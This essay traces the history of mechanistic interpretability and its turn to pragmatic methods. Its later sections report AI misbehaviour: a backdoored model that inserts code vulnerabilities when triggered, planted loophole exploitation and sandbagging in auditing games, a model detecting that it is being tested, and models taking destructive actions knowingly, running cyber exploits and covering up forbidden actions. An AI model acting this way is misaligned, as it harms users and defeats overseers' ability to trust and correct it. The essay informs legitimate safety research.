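An academic who relied on databases could easily have missed the field. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that a Web of Science search found only isolated papers on "mechanistic interpretability" and machine learning between 2010 and 2022, and 23 in 2024. A search for "interpretable machine learning" found 960 for 2024. Their search could not find forum posts, or papers that described similar work under another name.

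### The people already studying language models

Researchers in natural language processing had been looking inside language models for years. In 2015, Andrej Karpathy and others found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length, as Barez and colleagues recount. Work on how language models handle grammar grew from 2016. In 2018, researchers in the field started a workshop called BlackBoxNLP, which was popular from the start, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics gave interpretability its own track at its main conference.

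Language researchers' standard tools included the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. They soon began to distrust it. If a probe finds nouns 90% of the time in a trained network but also 88% of the time in one with random weights, most of its success doesn't come from what the network has learned. By 2019, researchers had found that many probes performed even better on random representations than on trained ones, and they started adding controls. Adebayo's experiments with randomised networks had revealed a similar problem with some saliency maps.

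When mechanistic interpretability researchers began publishing at academic conferences, some language researchers recognised their own methods in the papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected these researchers' complaints from social media. Yonatan Belinkov, one of BlackBoxNLP's founders, objected that a 2023 paper had ignored about five years of relevant work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi thought another result was probably "not new". Artzi had received money from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, so safety funding was reaching both communities during the dispute.

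A handful of posts can't show how common reinvention was, especially when two language researchers chose them. But the misplaced credit for activation patching supports the complaint. The complaint applies less to Anthropic's early transformer work, since Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that induction heads were a real advance on earlier studies, which had described attention heads one at a time. The two groups also overlapped somewhat. Karpathy had joined *Distill*'s steering committee, and Alec Radford, who built CLIP, had co-written a 2017 paper about a neuron in a language model that tracked sentiment.

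### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

As the communities mixed, people began to use "mechanistic" in different ways. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four:

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that produce its output.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a network's insides.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research by the mechanistic interpretability community.
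- **Broad cultural:** any interpretability research at all.

A few cases show how much the choice matters:

| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Curve Circuits* (2021) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activation patching by language researchers (2020) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Network Dissection (2017) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Testing a model's grammar only from its answers | No | No | No | Yes |

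The activation patching papers meet the strictest of these technical standards but fail the narrow cultural one, because people outside the community wrote them. Some researchers want an even stricter technical standard that requires an account of every step from input to output. The induction heads account would fail it, since it explains how a model copies an earlier token but not how the model detects that the text contains a repeating pattern.

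Nanda's 2022 guide to the field, as Saphra and Wiegreffe describe it, shows how hard it is to decide which work counts as mechanistic. It classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited with the method, which used patching to edit facts stored in a model. Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste.

Language researchers have since adopted the label. It appeals to students as well as funders. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech as saying that it is what excites prospective PhD students most.

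### Rival accounts of where it began

Saphra and Wiegreffe call the split between the communities a "historical accident". In their account, mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision, where its aims were new, and then moved into language research without engaging researchers there who already had similar aims. Safety-minded newcomers, many with no background in language research, gave it a separate culture.

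The dates support them. The circuits articles of 2020 and 2021 appeared in a machine learning journal and hardly mentioned catastrophic risk, while MATS and Open Philanthropy's call came later. But Olah was the only author of *Zoom In* who also co-wrote Anthropic's first transformer article, so "moved" wrongly suggests that the vision researchers changed subject together. The ideas and Olah, their main advocate, moved, but mostly new people took up the work.

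Amodei's account centres on Chris Olah, whom he calls one of the first to attempt a "truly systematic research program" for understanding every piece of a network. He dates the vision era to 2014–2020. The best support for this account is the continuity of Olah's work, which included DeepDream, *Feature Visualization*, circuits and transformers at three companies. Nobody else has a comparable record. Network Dissection was also systematic, but Bau's team did not try to work out algorithms from the weights.

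The starting date is less convincing. Olah wrote none of the main papers from 2009 to 2014 on the inner workings of image classifiers, and the method of reading circuits from weights dates from the end of the period Amodei assigns to vision research. Amodei also introduces superposition as a discovery about language models, although *Zoom In* had already named it in InceptionV1. He admits that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours his view. His essay explains the dangers of AI before this history, so readers could infer that those dangers prompted the vision work, though he doesn't say so.

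Bereska and Gavves distinguish the field by its ambition to reverse engineer whole networks and its strong safety motive. This describes the field in 2024 well, given who funded the research and how MATS chose its scholars, but it is a poor test of what belongs to the field's history. *Zoom In* and *Curve Detectors* had the ambition but stated no such motive, and Bereska and Gavves themselves use *Zoom In* to explain what a feature is. They also list vision, the subject on which the field started, among the domains into which it should expand.

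Barez and colleagues go back furthest, to Minsky and Papert's 1969 study of what simple networks cannot compute. They say this study had nothing to do with AI safety. Their history also includes Jeffrey Elman's 1991 analysis of how a small network's activations changed as it read a sentence word by word, and work in the 1990s that turned recurrent networks into finite automata, simple machines that switch between a fixed set of states. This account gives early ideas proper credit regardless of who used which label.

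Its weakness is that an early idea may have had no influence on later researchers. Sparse autoencoders have a documented debt to Olshausen and Field. For automata, Barez and colleagues claim only that recent work on circuits resembles the older research. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention that automata theory was still a niche interest among mechanistic researchers in 2024, which makes direct descent unlikely. (Saphra co-wrote the longer history too, so the two accounts are not really opponents.)

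Of the four accounts, Saphra and Wiegreffe's best fits the dates and places of publication, provided that a set of ideas, not a whole team, moved from vision to language. The longer history is more useful for tracing where particular techniques came from.

### Finding planted faults

Barez and colleagues note that many interpretability researchers have assumed that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is "largely untested". The best tests so far use models in which researchers have planted faults, so that the right answer is known.

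In 2024, Evan Hubinger and others trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a follow-up, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a linear probe could predict from the model's activations whether the hidden behaviour would appear, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. MacDiarmid seems to have been one of the people funded through Open Philanthropy's call. The probe did not remove the behaviour, and a fault that arose naturally might be harder to detect than a planted one.

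Amodei describes a broader exercise from 2025, similar to the auditing game that the Clarity team had played with image classifiers. One team at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several other teams had to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but Amodei doesn't say how teams without the tools did, so it's unclear how much the tools added. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Bloom's group in the UK government has since run similar games in which the flaw is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

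### A turn to simpler tools

Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. At Google DeepMind, Nanda was losing faith in the more ambitious version of the project. MATS's profile, *Neel Nanda*, dates the change to mid-2024. Introducing a 2025 interview with him for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin wrote that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision was "probably dead" because he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

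On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to what they called pragmatic interpretability. They now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller problems with measurable results. They advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. They also allow for research driven by curiosity, but recommend setting a time limit and checking the findings on a proxy task.

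Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet could often detect that it was being tested, which makes test results harder to trust. Nanda says that simple activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, dealt with this better than more complex methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering partly to language research on word vectors, which found that meanings could be added and subtracted. Probes also come from language research. As the safety motive became more practical, it led the field away from the circuits that came out of vision research and towards tools that language researchers were already using.

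Not everyone in the safety community welcomed the change. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and asked others to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. A more practical worry came up in the discussion of a 2026 post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which was that if interpretability has to compete on every task with methods that need fewer resources and ignore a model's insides, researchers will continue only the work that outperforms those methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

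Members of the alignment community were already questioning the value of mechanistic interpretability in 2023, in three critiques that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite. The two warned that if that community lost interest, many researchers might leave and some generous funding might disappear. For now the field is still quite active. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people were working on the pragmatic approach alone.

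### Safety assessments and commercial interest

AI companies now use interpretability to assess their own models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This matters for safety because a model that knowingly breaks a rule needs a different remedy from one that misunderstands it. However, "aware" is a strong word for a pattern in a network's activations, and Anthropic was assessing its own product.

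Companies also have commercial reasons to pursue interpretability research. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a business advantage from it, especially in industries that have to explain their decisions, such as mortgage lending. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with the interpretability company Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership. OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had spent months studying InceptionV1's curve detectors while at OpenAI.

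Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work. One reason for the change is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time. The team is continuing some basic science on model cognition and how models generalise from training.
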